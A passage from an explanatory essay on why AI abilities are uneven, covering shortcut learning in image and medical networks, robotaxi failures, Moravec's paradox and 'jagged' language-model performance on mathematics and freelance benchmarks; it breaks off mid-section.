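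At least three rules fit those training pictures. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures shows that shape is the intended rule, and training rewards any rule that scores well. The usual training methods also tend to produce simple rules, and once one feature predicts the answer, they do little to make the network learn others.

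Ordinary tests don't expose the problem. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, so the test data has the same regularities as the training data.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 recorded vehicles to predict which way each will move. In 999 cases the vehicle moves the way it faces, and in the other case a tow truck is pulling it backwards. A model that had learned only "vehicles move the way they face" would be wrong in one case. A better rule would use each vehicle's recent positions, but those measurements are noisy. If the noise made that rule wrong in 5 cases, training would favour the facing rule.

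Testing would probably favour it too. In another 1,000 vehicles from the same traffic, the chance that none is moving backwards is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

so the facing rule would get a perfect score in more than a third of such tests.

Now suppose a robotaxi is waiting in a side street while a tow truck passes from left to right, pulling another truck backwards. The towed truck faces left, so the model predicts that it will move left, out of the way. The robotaxi pulls out behind the tow truck and into the towed truck's path. Any other robotaxi with the same model would probably do the same. A real network might use both the direction a vehicle faces and the direction it is moving, but if the first has almost always been right, it could outweigh the second when they disagree.

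More data of the same sort may not help much. A million vehicles would include about 1,000 moving backwards. A large network might learn to treat those as exceptions, but the rule that vehicles move in the direction they face would still be right 99.9 percent of the time. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that even very large datasets usually leave many shortcuts open.

Animals take shortcuts as well. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by colour turned out to be smelling the paint. A shortcut therefore leads to an unhumanlike error only when it relies on something that people wouldn't.

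### Texture and unusual poses

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by their shape, as people mostly do. It used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a standard network of the period.

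The researchers then retrained the same kind of network on photographs restyled as paintings, which removed the link between texture and object. The share of its answers based on shape rose to 81 percent. This is good evidence for the shortcut account, because the network's preference for texture changed when that link was removed.

Whether the shortcut was texture is now disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the mixed pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which made networks more likely to answer by texture. The "texture" also contained pieces of shape. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

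Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. A ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys small shapes such as a wheel or an ear, it kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. The same network trained by newer methods kept 62 percent. The older networks did depend on narrower evidence than people, but that evidence was mostly local shape, and better training removed much of the difference. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that the original score, because it is a ratio, can be similar for two networks even if one uses both cues far better.

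Waymo's cars are probably less prone to this shortcut than camera-only cars, because lidar measures shape directly. None of the recorded failures seems to have come from confusion about texture.

Tests with unusual poses are closer to the problem of a truck facing the wrong way. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) made computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus. Google's Inception-v3 network named the objects correctly in 83 percent of ordinary views. When the researchers placed and rotated the objects at random, the network labeled the median object correctly in only 3.09 percent of poses. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct answer into a wrong one.

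The test was harsh, since random poses include distant and upside-down buses that a car would almost never encounter, and the network had 1,000 labels to choose from. Alcorn and colleagues also found that over 99 percent of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 fooled two other networks trained on the same images. This overlap is weak evidence of correlated errors, because networks that fail on nearly all random poses will fail on nearly all the same ones by chance.

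In a later study, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and AI systems pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, with two possible names for each picture.

| Observer | Correct on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, with unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| SWAG, the best of five networks trained only for vision | 70.1% |
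| Guessing | 50% |

The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network got them wrong, which makes networks look worse. On the rest, SWAG scored 82 percent and people still scored close to 100. People who saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds did about as well as the networks, though they made different mistakes.

Gemini's score shows that a learned system can handle odd poses. GPT-4 and Claude models of the same generation did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, so large models did not automatically have this ability. *PoseBench* (2026) similarly finds that general-purpose vision models represent an object's pose, but that larger models aren't consistently better at it.

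### X-rays that give away the hospital

Medical images provide the clearest evidence that a shortcut can survive normal testing. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. They scored the network by the chance that it would rank a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

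Anyone who knew where each scan came from could have achieved much of the higher score. About 91 percent of the scans with pneumonia were from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 percent of those without. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan. Given one scan with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH, which happens 73 percent of the time. In another 25 percent of pairs, both scans come from the same place, and the model will get half of those right by chance.

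0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test scans. They also trained a network to identify which hospital a scan came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the scans from these two hospitals.

The researchers then tested the suspected cause by varying how much pneumonia rates differed between the two hospitals in the training scans. When the rates were the same, the network did about as well in Indiana as on scans from its own hospitals. When the rate was ten times higher at one hospital, the network's score on its own hospitals' scans rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

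Newer medical models still have related problems. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that ten models for analysing tissue slides all strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from. When the models got a cancer type wrong, it was often because the slide resembled slides of another cancer from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later analysis of 20 such models. Those with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Shortcuts can also be hard to find. In *Mask of Truth*, covering parts of the image exposed a shortcut in chest X-ray models, but the same check on the accuracy of glaucoma models gave no sign of one.

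Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add one disease to X-rays of healthy chests. The edits also raised the predicted chance of other diseases in the four diagnostic models they tested. Some of those rises may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart without being instructed to. Training a model on the edited scans removed most of the effect and improved its results on outside data for five of six diseases. But each edited scan had only one added disease, and the training partly introduced a new shortcut, in which the model tended to underrate a disease when another was present.

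A robotaxi company that trains and tests in the same cities runs a similar risk. Waymo's low crash rates in several cities are some evidence that its system doesn't rely on shortcuts that work in only one place, though the company presumably trains on data from each city.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered to make a network give the wrong answer, often with changes too small for people to notice. A network may correctly label a picture of an elephant, then confidently label it a clock after such a change.

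Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the image changes that cause these errors exploit patterns that help to predict what is in a picture, so the errors are not pure malfunctions. The patterns are fragile and mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the two main findings behind this view. First, networks trained only on adversarial images still did well on new, natural ones. If the changes that make one network see a dog as a "cat" can teach another network to recognise real cats, they must carry some information about cats. Second, when the researchers removed the fragile patterns from the training images, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate.

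On this view, the fragile patterns are shortcuts that people can't see. But they don't account for every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates images that use such patterns from others that exploit a blind spot in one network.

People may be slightly sensitive to the same patterns. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 odd patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. When asked to pick out the network's label from a pair that included a random one, people were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that people made educated guesses from features such as colour, and that agreement fell almost to chance under tighter controls.

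Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using subtler changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that networks scored as more catlike a few percentage points more often than chance. Changes that barely influence people can reverse a network's answer.

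The research on adversarial images matters here because it shows that a network can be accurate for reasons nobody would guess by looking at the pictures. None of the recorded robotaxi failures involved an adversarial image.

### Larger models and driving models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests whether shortcuts are just a weakness of small, old networks or persist in larger ones, using 194 models trained on images with captions. In the hardest test, the models had to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each image showed a car pasted onto a city or country background with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. A model that relies on the surroundings will mistake a pickup on a city street beside a traffic light for a city car.

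The researchers scored each model on whichever combination it handled worst. Model size had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ordinary pictures but only 0.05 with this worst-case score. When they compared models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse about as often as it did better.

Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7 percent in the worst case, compared with 54.1 percent for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Three models with ordinary accuracy between 83 and 85 percent had worst-case scores of 31, 74 and 86 percent. With only two possible answers, 31 percent is worse than guessing, so the surroundings must have pushed that model toward wrong answers.

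These models had at most 3.6 billion adjustable values, so the result may not hold for today's leading models. But *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 larger models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best at the time often relied on misleading associations. Extra training on artificial examples helped the models handle misleading associations they had not seen before, but somewhat lowered their overall performance.

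Driving models have their own shortcut, which researchers call causal confusion. Suppose a model learns by imitating a human driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light. At ten recordings a second, that gives 300 examples, and in 299 of them the driver's next action is to stay still. A model that learns "if stopped, stay stopped" is almost always right on these examples without using the light, but when it drives the car, it will never start again after stopping.

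*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that recent end-to-end models can still rely on the car's own speed and motion in this way instead of the scene around it. Developers have known about the problem for years. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), ChauffeurNet, an early model from Waymo's researchers, randomly dropped the car's past motion during training so that the model could not depend on it. Researchers are still proposing remedies, such as the training method that Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *CausalVAD*. This suggests that nobody has fully solved the problem.

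Some developers hope that reasoning in words will make a model attend to the right causes. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five small models on videos of accidents. One version of each model had to write what would have prevented the accident before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep going. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this step raised the share of correct answers from 22 to 46 percent when the right choice was to stop, but lowered it from 59 to 45 percent when the right choice was to keep going. A model that had only become more cautious would show the same pattern.

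Oh and Lee then covered objects in the videos. People changed their decision only when the covered object had contributed to the accident. The models changed theirs about as often when the object was irrelevant. With written reasoning, these models seem to take a shortcut in the language instead of the images. A sensible written explanation is therefore weak evidence that a driving model used the right part of the scene. The result does not show that Waymo's Gemini-trained component has the same flaw, because the models tested were research models with 1 to 7 billion adjustable values.

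### Which car failures fit

The towed pickup and the articulated bus fit the shortcut account best. A towed vehicle usually stays in line with the one towing it, and the two halves of an articulated bus usually move together, so in both cases a rule that nearly always works would have produced the error.

The simplest shortcut, predicting that vehicles move the way they face, does not explain the error with the towed pickup. The pickup faced backwards and Waymo's car approached from behind, so software that relied on this shortcut would have predicted that the pickup was coming towards the car, which should have made the car brake. If a shortcut was involved, it probably concerned how towed objects follow the vehicle towing them.

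The bus crash is also ambiguous evidence of shortcut learning. Cruise reported that the error could occur only if the bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. The software may therefore have kept its forecast about the hidden section for a limited time. A network could have learned to do that, or an engineer could have set the time by hand. Neither company disclosed the cause, so a learned shortcut is only an inference for both crashes.

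Shortcut learning explains errors poorly where engineers chose the rule, as with Uber's delayed braking and Cruise's pullover after a collision. Engineers probably also chose the priority behind Waymo's school-bus recall and the rule that made its cars slow for floodwater instead of stopping.

Some written rules resemble shortcuts. Uber's software assigned a goal to pedestrians only at crosswalks, which works for most people who cross there but fails for everyone else. But engineers can read such a rule and see that it leaves out jaywalkers, while they may discover a rule spread across millions of learned values only when it fails.

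The evidence in the remaining cases could support either explanation. A network might have learned that poles are harmless because those in its training data nearly always stood beyond the edge of the road, or somebody might have set the pole's damage score too low. Koopman suggests that a car treated a school bus's stop sign like an ordinary one, which would be a shortcut, but Waymo gives a different reason. The cars that failed to recognise closed freeway lanes may have learned that an empty lane is an open one, but Waymo has not disclosed what their software relied on.

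People can easily invent a shortcut to explain almost any error after it happens. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule depends on who is judging, so shortcut learning explains a particular failure only if someone can identify the misleading feature and show that changing it changes the result. Zech and colleagues did this for hospitals, but only the robotaxi companies have the software needed to do it for their cars.

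The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a broader explanation in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* (2023). He argued that learned systems struggle with "edge cases" because they depend on resemblance to their training data, whereas people can reason about a parade they have never seen. Rare situations have continued to cause trouble, though they have not prevented Waymo from achieving a very low crash rate. But rarity alone doesn't predict which error a car will make. If the car has learned a shortcut, it should treat the strange case as if it were the usual one, as Waymo's software may have done with the pickup.

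The cause also affects how many other errors a repair prevents. If an engineer finds a bad written rule about towed vehicles, correcting it fixes the rule for all of them. Correcting a learned rule may take more than adding the failure to the training data. When Alcorn and colleagues trained a network on the poses it had misclassified, it did not get much better at recognising other objects of the same types in unusual poses. If Waymo's error came from a shortcut and the company fixed it by training on similar pickups, its cars might still misjudge a boat trailer that swings out of line.

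## Does Moravec's paradox predict what AI finds hard?

Shortcut learning can explain why a system fails in a strange case, but it doesn't predict which kinds of task will be hard for AI. Moravec's paradox is the best-known attempt to predict this. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) quotes the passage at length.

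Many people now use "Moravec's paradox" for the broader claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* separates this popular version from the original, which was about how much computation is needed for reasoning and for perception.

### Blocks, chess and evolution

The idea came from experience with early robots. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed.

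Marvin Minsky worked on a robot at MIT that built towers from blocks, which he describes in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). The robot needed hundreds of small programs, and the programmers had to account for things no adult would think to mention, such as not reusing a block that is already part of the tower. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." Rodney Brooks, also an MIT roboticist, later complained that early researchers had equated intelligence with what highly educated scientists found challenging, such as chess, and had ignored what small children do without effort, such as telling a cup from a chair.

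Moravec explained the pattern by evolution:

1. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made large parts of the brain very good at both.
2. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so the brain is still poor at it.
3. The old skills are mostly unconscious and nearly everyone has them, so they seem easy. Reasoning takes effort, so it seems hard.
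4. To match people, engineers have to equal whatever evolution achieved. The skills that seem easiest are therefore the hardest to copy.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts most of this but argues that a skill's age alone does not make it hard for AI. Communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. According to Erdil, a hard skill must also have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction, and an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly.

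Erdil also argues that evolution supplied only the brain's general design and its way of learning, and that each child has to learn the rest, because the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits each. Erdil estimates that the brain's 100 trillion connections would take up 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. Engineers might then make up for a less efficient way of learning by using more data, in which case how long ago a skill evolved would matter less.

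### Theorems and household chores

In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, the model worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. Few people could match that score. Most adults can learn to stay out of a coned-off lane, yet in November 2026 Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes often enough for California to bar them from its freeways. This contrast looks like strong support for Moravec's paradox.

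The contrast between AI's success in mathematics and its failures in driving is weaker evidence for Moravec's paradox than it looks, because it sets a celebrated success against the worst failures of a fleet that usually drives well. Suppose a system succeeds in only one of every 1,000 attempts at a proof. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the failed attempts matter little. A robotaxi that handles 999 of every 1,000 school buses correctly will make about five mistakes in 5,000 encounters, and each mistake could hurt a child.

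Household robots are better evidence for the paradox. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 12 percent of "real household tasks" but have an 89.4 percent success rate on RLBench, which tests robot arms in simulation. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12 percent figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities, where the top team fully completed 12.4 percent of tasks.

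BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulation too, so "real" describes the kind of chore rather than a physical robot in someone's kitchen. The gap between the two scores may largely reflect the length of the tasks. If a chore has 19 steps and a robot gets each one right 89.4 percent of the time, it will complete the whole chore with a probability of

0.894^19 ≈ 0.12.

This is only an illustration, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and errors in successive steps are not independent. But it shows how a robot fairly good at each movement could still score only 12 percent if it cannot recover from a slip. AI systems that do no physical work have a similar weakness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) lists recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a difficulty for general-purpose AI.

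The 12 percent also has no measured human score to compare it with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) sets the human score at 100 percent because people do such chores routinely. People would probably do worse if they had to work through a robot's cameras and grippers. Even so, the difference between 12 percent and ordinary human competence is too large for scoring alone to explain.

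In 1991, Moravec predicted that robots able to clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients would arrive between about 2000 and 2010, and "quite superhuman" reasoning programs within 40 years. The second forecast now looks reasonable, at least in mathematics, but the robots are well over a decade late.

A lack of computing power doesn't explain the delay. Moravec thought the first such robots would need a billion operations per second, and that matching a whole human brain would take ten trillion. Erdil's estimate for the brain is 10 to 1,000 times higher, which is still, in Erdil's view, similar to the power of a single H100 AI chip. Robots today can use far more computation than Moravec thought necessary, so they must lack something else.

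### Old and new skills in driving

Robotaxis fit the paradox badly. They are best at watching the road and reacting, skills that people share with other animals. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead far less often than human drivers do. The cars' recent failures involved traffic cones, the stop arms of school buses and police hand signals, whose meanings depend on conventions about a century old at most. If skills that are new to humans were easy to automate, the cars should have had less trouble with these signals than with a child running into the road.

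A defender of the paradox could reply that a robotaxi avoids the hardest parts of perception and movement. Lidar measures distance directly, whereas an animal must infer it from what it sees. The car also moves on wheels over pavement, and its software controls little more than steering, braking and acceleration. Folding a shirt takes many more kinds of movement, and the shirt changes shape whenever it is touched.

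The failures may also involve old skills. To follow a hand signal, a driver has to understand what another person wants, which people could do long before there were roads. Infants learn to keep track of hidden objects, but Cruise's software had trouble when the front of a bus disappeared from view, and the Waymo car apparently moved off when it lost sight of an officer.

These replies are reasonable, but they make the paradox less useful for prediction. Driving combines skills that evolved long ago with newer ones, and almost any result will fit the paradox if we decide afterwards which skills mattered. In 2009, someone using the paradox to predict where driverless cars would fail would probably have named pedestrians before traffic cones.

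### Objections from Newell and Narayanan

Even before *Mind Children*, the AI pioneer Allen Newell called the idea a "myth" in a history of the field (Newell, 1983). He traced it to a division among researchers. One group wrote programs that manipulated symbols to play games and prove theorems. The other used systems of continuous quantities, including early neural networks, to recognise letters, speech and images. Each group worked on the tasks that suited its method, so a difference between methods could look like a difference between reasoning and perception.

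Later events partly support Newell. Neural networks greatly improved object recognition around 2012, and later ones now prove theorems too. So which tasks were hard for AI depended a good deal on the methods of the time.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it mostly reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers seldom discuss the easy ones because they are trivial, or the hard ones because they offer little hope of progress. They concentrate on tasks that only people do easily, which make good tests of AI, and on tasks that only computers do easily, which lead to useful products.

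An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Knowing how hard a task is for people would then not help us predict how hard it is for AI. But suppose researchers study all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and only 10 from each of the two remaining groups. Of the 110 tasks they study that are easy for people, 100, or 91 percent, will be hard for AI.

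This objection is strong against the popular version of the paradox but weaker against Moravec's narrower claim about perception and movement. It doesn't affect the still weaker claim that some things that are easy for people are hard for machines. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) treats it as a fallacy to assume that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines. A few clear exceptions are enough to disprove this assumption, however researchers choose their tasks.

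Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in closed domains, where the rules are fixed and complete, and broke down on practical problems. Reasoning about law or medicine requires common sense, which believers in the paradox usually consider hard for AI. Abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn on its own. The Olympiad result shows that AI reasoning now goes far beyond those early programs, but mathematics has fixed rules, so the result doesn't refute Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains.

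### Data, checking and the cost of trials

The amount of training data might determine how hard a skill is for AI, if the skill's age doesn't. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer quoted by Gurevich and Blass, compared a language model's training text with what a young child sees. The text was about 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, or 50 times as much. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know from the physical world rather than from language.

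Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn how objects behave, with far less visual data. For language, however, machines have more data than children. According to Margondai and colleagues, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Machines therefore could not easily learn language from as little data as children do, but there was enough text to make up for that.

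Driving companies can collect data on a similar scale. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, about 450 times what a person covers by driving 12,000 miles a year for 50 years. This data should help most with common events, such as a car braking ahead, and least with rare ones, such as a police traffic break. The failures with school buses don't fit this pattern, since the cars encounter school buses often.

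Another possibility is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result. Narayanan suggests that a chess program improves because it can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, whereas nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. Mathematical proofs written in the language Lean provide similar feedback because a computer can check every step. Stanford HAI notes that physical tasks are harder to score consistently because surroundings and hardware vary and there are many acceptable ways to do the same job.

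Differences in how easily software can check driving could also explain why robotaxis do some things well and others badly. Software can easily detect a collision in a simulator, but it can detect that a car has entered a closed lane only if it has correctly identified the lane as closed. If the grading software misinterprets the traffic cones in the same way as the car, it will mark the mistake as correct.

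But some of the support for this explanation is circular. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has overtaken experts on tasks that are "bounded, well-specified, evaluable", but researchers can only document this on tasks where they can score both the AI and the experts.

The time and expense of trials matter too. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks' argument that AI research should be based on mobile robots, argues for working in software instead, partly because experiments there are cheap. If a robot needs five minutes for each attempt at a chore, a million attempts will take it nine and a half years of nonstop work. A thousand robots could finish in three and a half days, but someone would have to buy them, repair them and tidy up after every attempt. Simulation avoids most of this time and expense, but the 12 percent score came from a simulation, so slow and expensive trials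 can't be the whole problem.

### Which predictions hold

The table compares AI's record on four tasks with what each explanation would have led us to expect.

| Task | AI's record | Age of the skill | Amount of data | Automatic checking | Cost of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Good | Good | Unclear | Good | Good |
| Household chores | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Reacting to traffic | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
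| Closed lanes and hand signals | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The contrast between theorems and chores, the most common evidence for Moravec's paradox, does little to support it over the alternatives, because nearly all of them predict the same contrast. The explanations make different predictions about the two driving tasks. The explanation based on the age of the skill gets both wrong, while those based on data and checking do better. But four tasks are very few, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows the results. Knowing the results beforehand also makes the paradox hard to test on cars.

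Erdil's forecasts from December 2024 are a fairer test, because they came before most of the results. Erdil expected AI to automate mathematics, the reasoning parts of research and software engineering before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. That order has held so far. But Erdil took training data into account as well as evolution, so the forecasts' success doesn't show that evolution explains the order.

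Erdil also proposed a way to estimate how heavily evolution has optimised a skill without guessing at the skill's history. If, after equal training, the best people are far better than the average person, as in chess, the skill is probably new and AI should master it early. Most adults can learn to drive adequately, so this rule would probably have placed driving among the later jobs to be automated. But Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week while robots still failed at most household chores.

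Moravec's claim has held up best for skilled movement, especially handling objects in a cluttered home. It has held up poorly for perception, at least for recognising common objects and reacting to traffic. Household robots could eventually show whether how long ago a skill evolved or the conditions for training matter more to how hard AI finds it. Suppose developers obtain plentiful recordings of chores and a reliable way to score robots' attempts automatically. If robots then improve as quickly as AI did in mathematics, the age of the skill was never the main obstacle. If they still progress slowly, Moravec's explanation will look much stronger.

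## Do language models show the same pattern, and can evidence from cars be applied to them?

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude work with text, images and computer files, and never have to fold a shirt or stop for a school bus. If their abilities are uneven too, the difficulty of acting in the physical world can't be the only reason. The word "jagged" entered the debate through research on language models, and people later applied it to cars.

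### How "jagged" came into use

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the term in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, posted in September 2023. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. On a set of 18 tasks that suited the model, such as inventing a new shoe and planning its launch, consultants who had GPT-4 finished 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 percent higher.

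The researchers chose another task because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. Consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained details that changed what the spreadsheet seemed to mean. About 84 percent of those without AI reached the right answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to.

The tasks on either side of this "frontier" seemed about equally hard to people, so the consultants could not easily tell where GPT-4 would fail. But the experiment included only one task outside the frontier, chosen because the model would do badly on it, so it shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

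Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's AI team, began writing about "jagged intelligence" on July 25, 2024. His example was that models able to solve complex maths problems would also answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, pointed out the earlier paper three minutes later, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it, according to *Phrase*, a message from O'Toole (2026) to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

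Karpathy's post *Jagged Intelligence* also compared the models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving skills are "highly correlated" and grow together from birth to adulthood. We can assume that someone who can do calculus can also compare two decimals. Karpathy did not consider the models' flaws fundamental, and attributed them mainly to a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", meaning a sense of what they can and can't do.

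The term has since appeared in official documents. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues used it to describe leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture or reason about physical space.

Some of these weaknesses look like shortcut learning. In the Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis, but a model that had learned to use every number in a school maths problem would probably subtract the 5. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like the kiwis' size substantially lowered the scores of every model they tested.

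### Research mathematics and freelance work

Current models no longer have trouble with school maths. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When its top level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent.

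The same model does much worse at ordinary paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in 23 categories such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself, gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

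In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for that model, or about 99 projects, and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise came from better working conditions, because in its July tests the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

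The freelance benchmark compares each piece of work with a specialist's, so scores of 97.6 and 20.8 percent do not prove that advanced mathematics is easier for GPT-6 Astra than drawing a floor plan. Few people could produce an animated advertisement, a ring design and a bathroom plan to a professional standard, so one person attempting all 240 projects might also score badly. Even a team of specialists might score below 100 percent. If two equally skilled professionals did the same project, judges would rate the second one's work at least as good as the first's between 50 and 100 percent of the time, depending on how often they called a tie. A score of 41.3 percent may therefore be closer to professional standard than it looks.

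A better sign of unevenness is that the time a project takes a professional does not predict whether an agent will succeed. In coding, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but across the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time people needed increased. In July, agents could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly. Working time is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a long job may just be repetitive. Still, it would have given a client little help in choosing which jobs to give to an agent.

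The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes freelance work difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed discussion with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

### Impossible chess puzzles

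Mineault and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that success rates are an incomplete measure because the kind of failure matters as well as the number. They asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each of which the player could win in one move.

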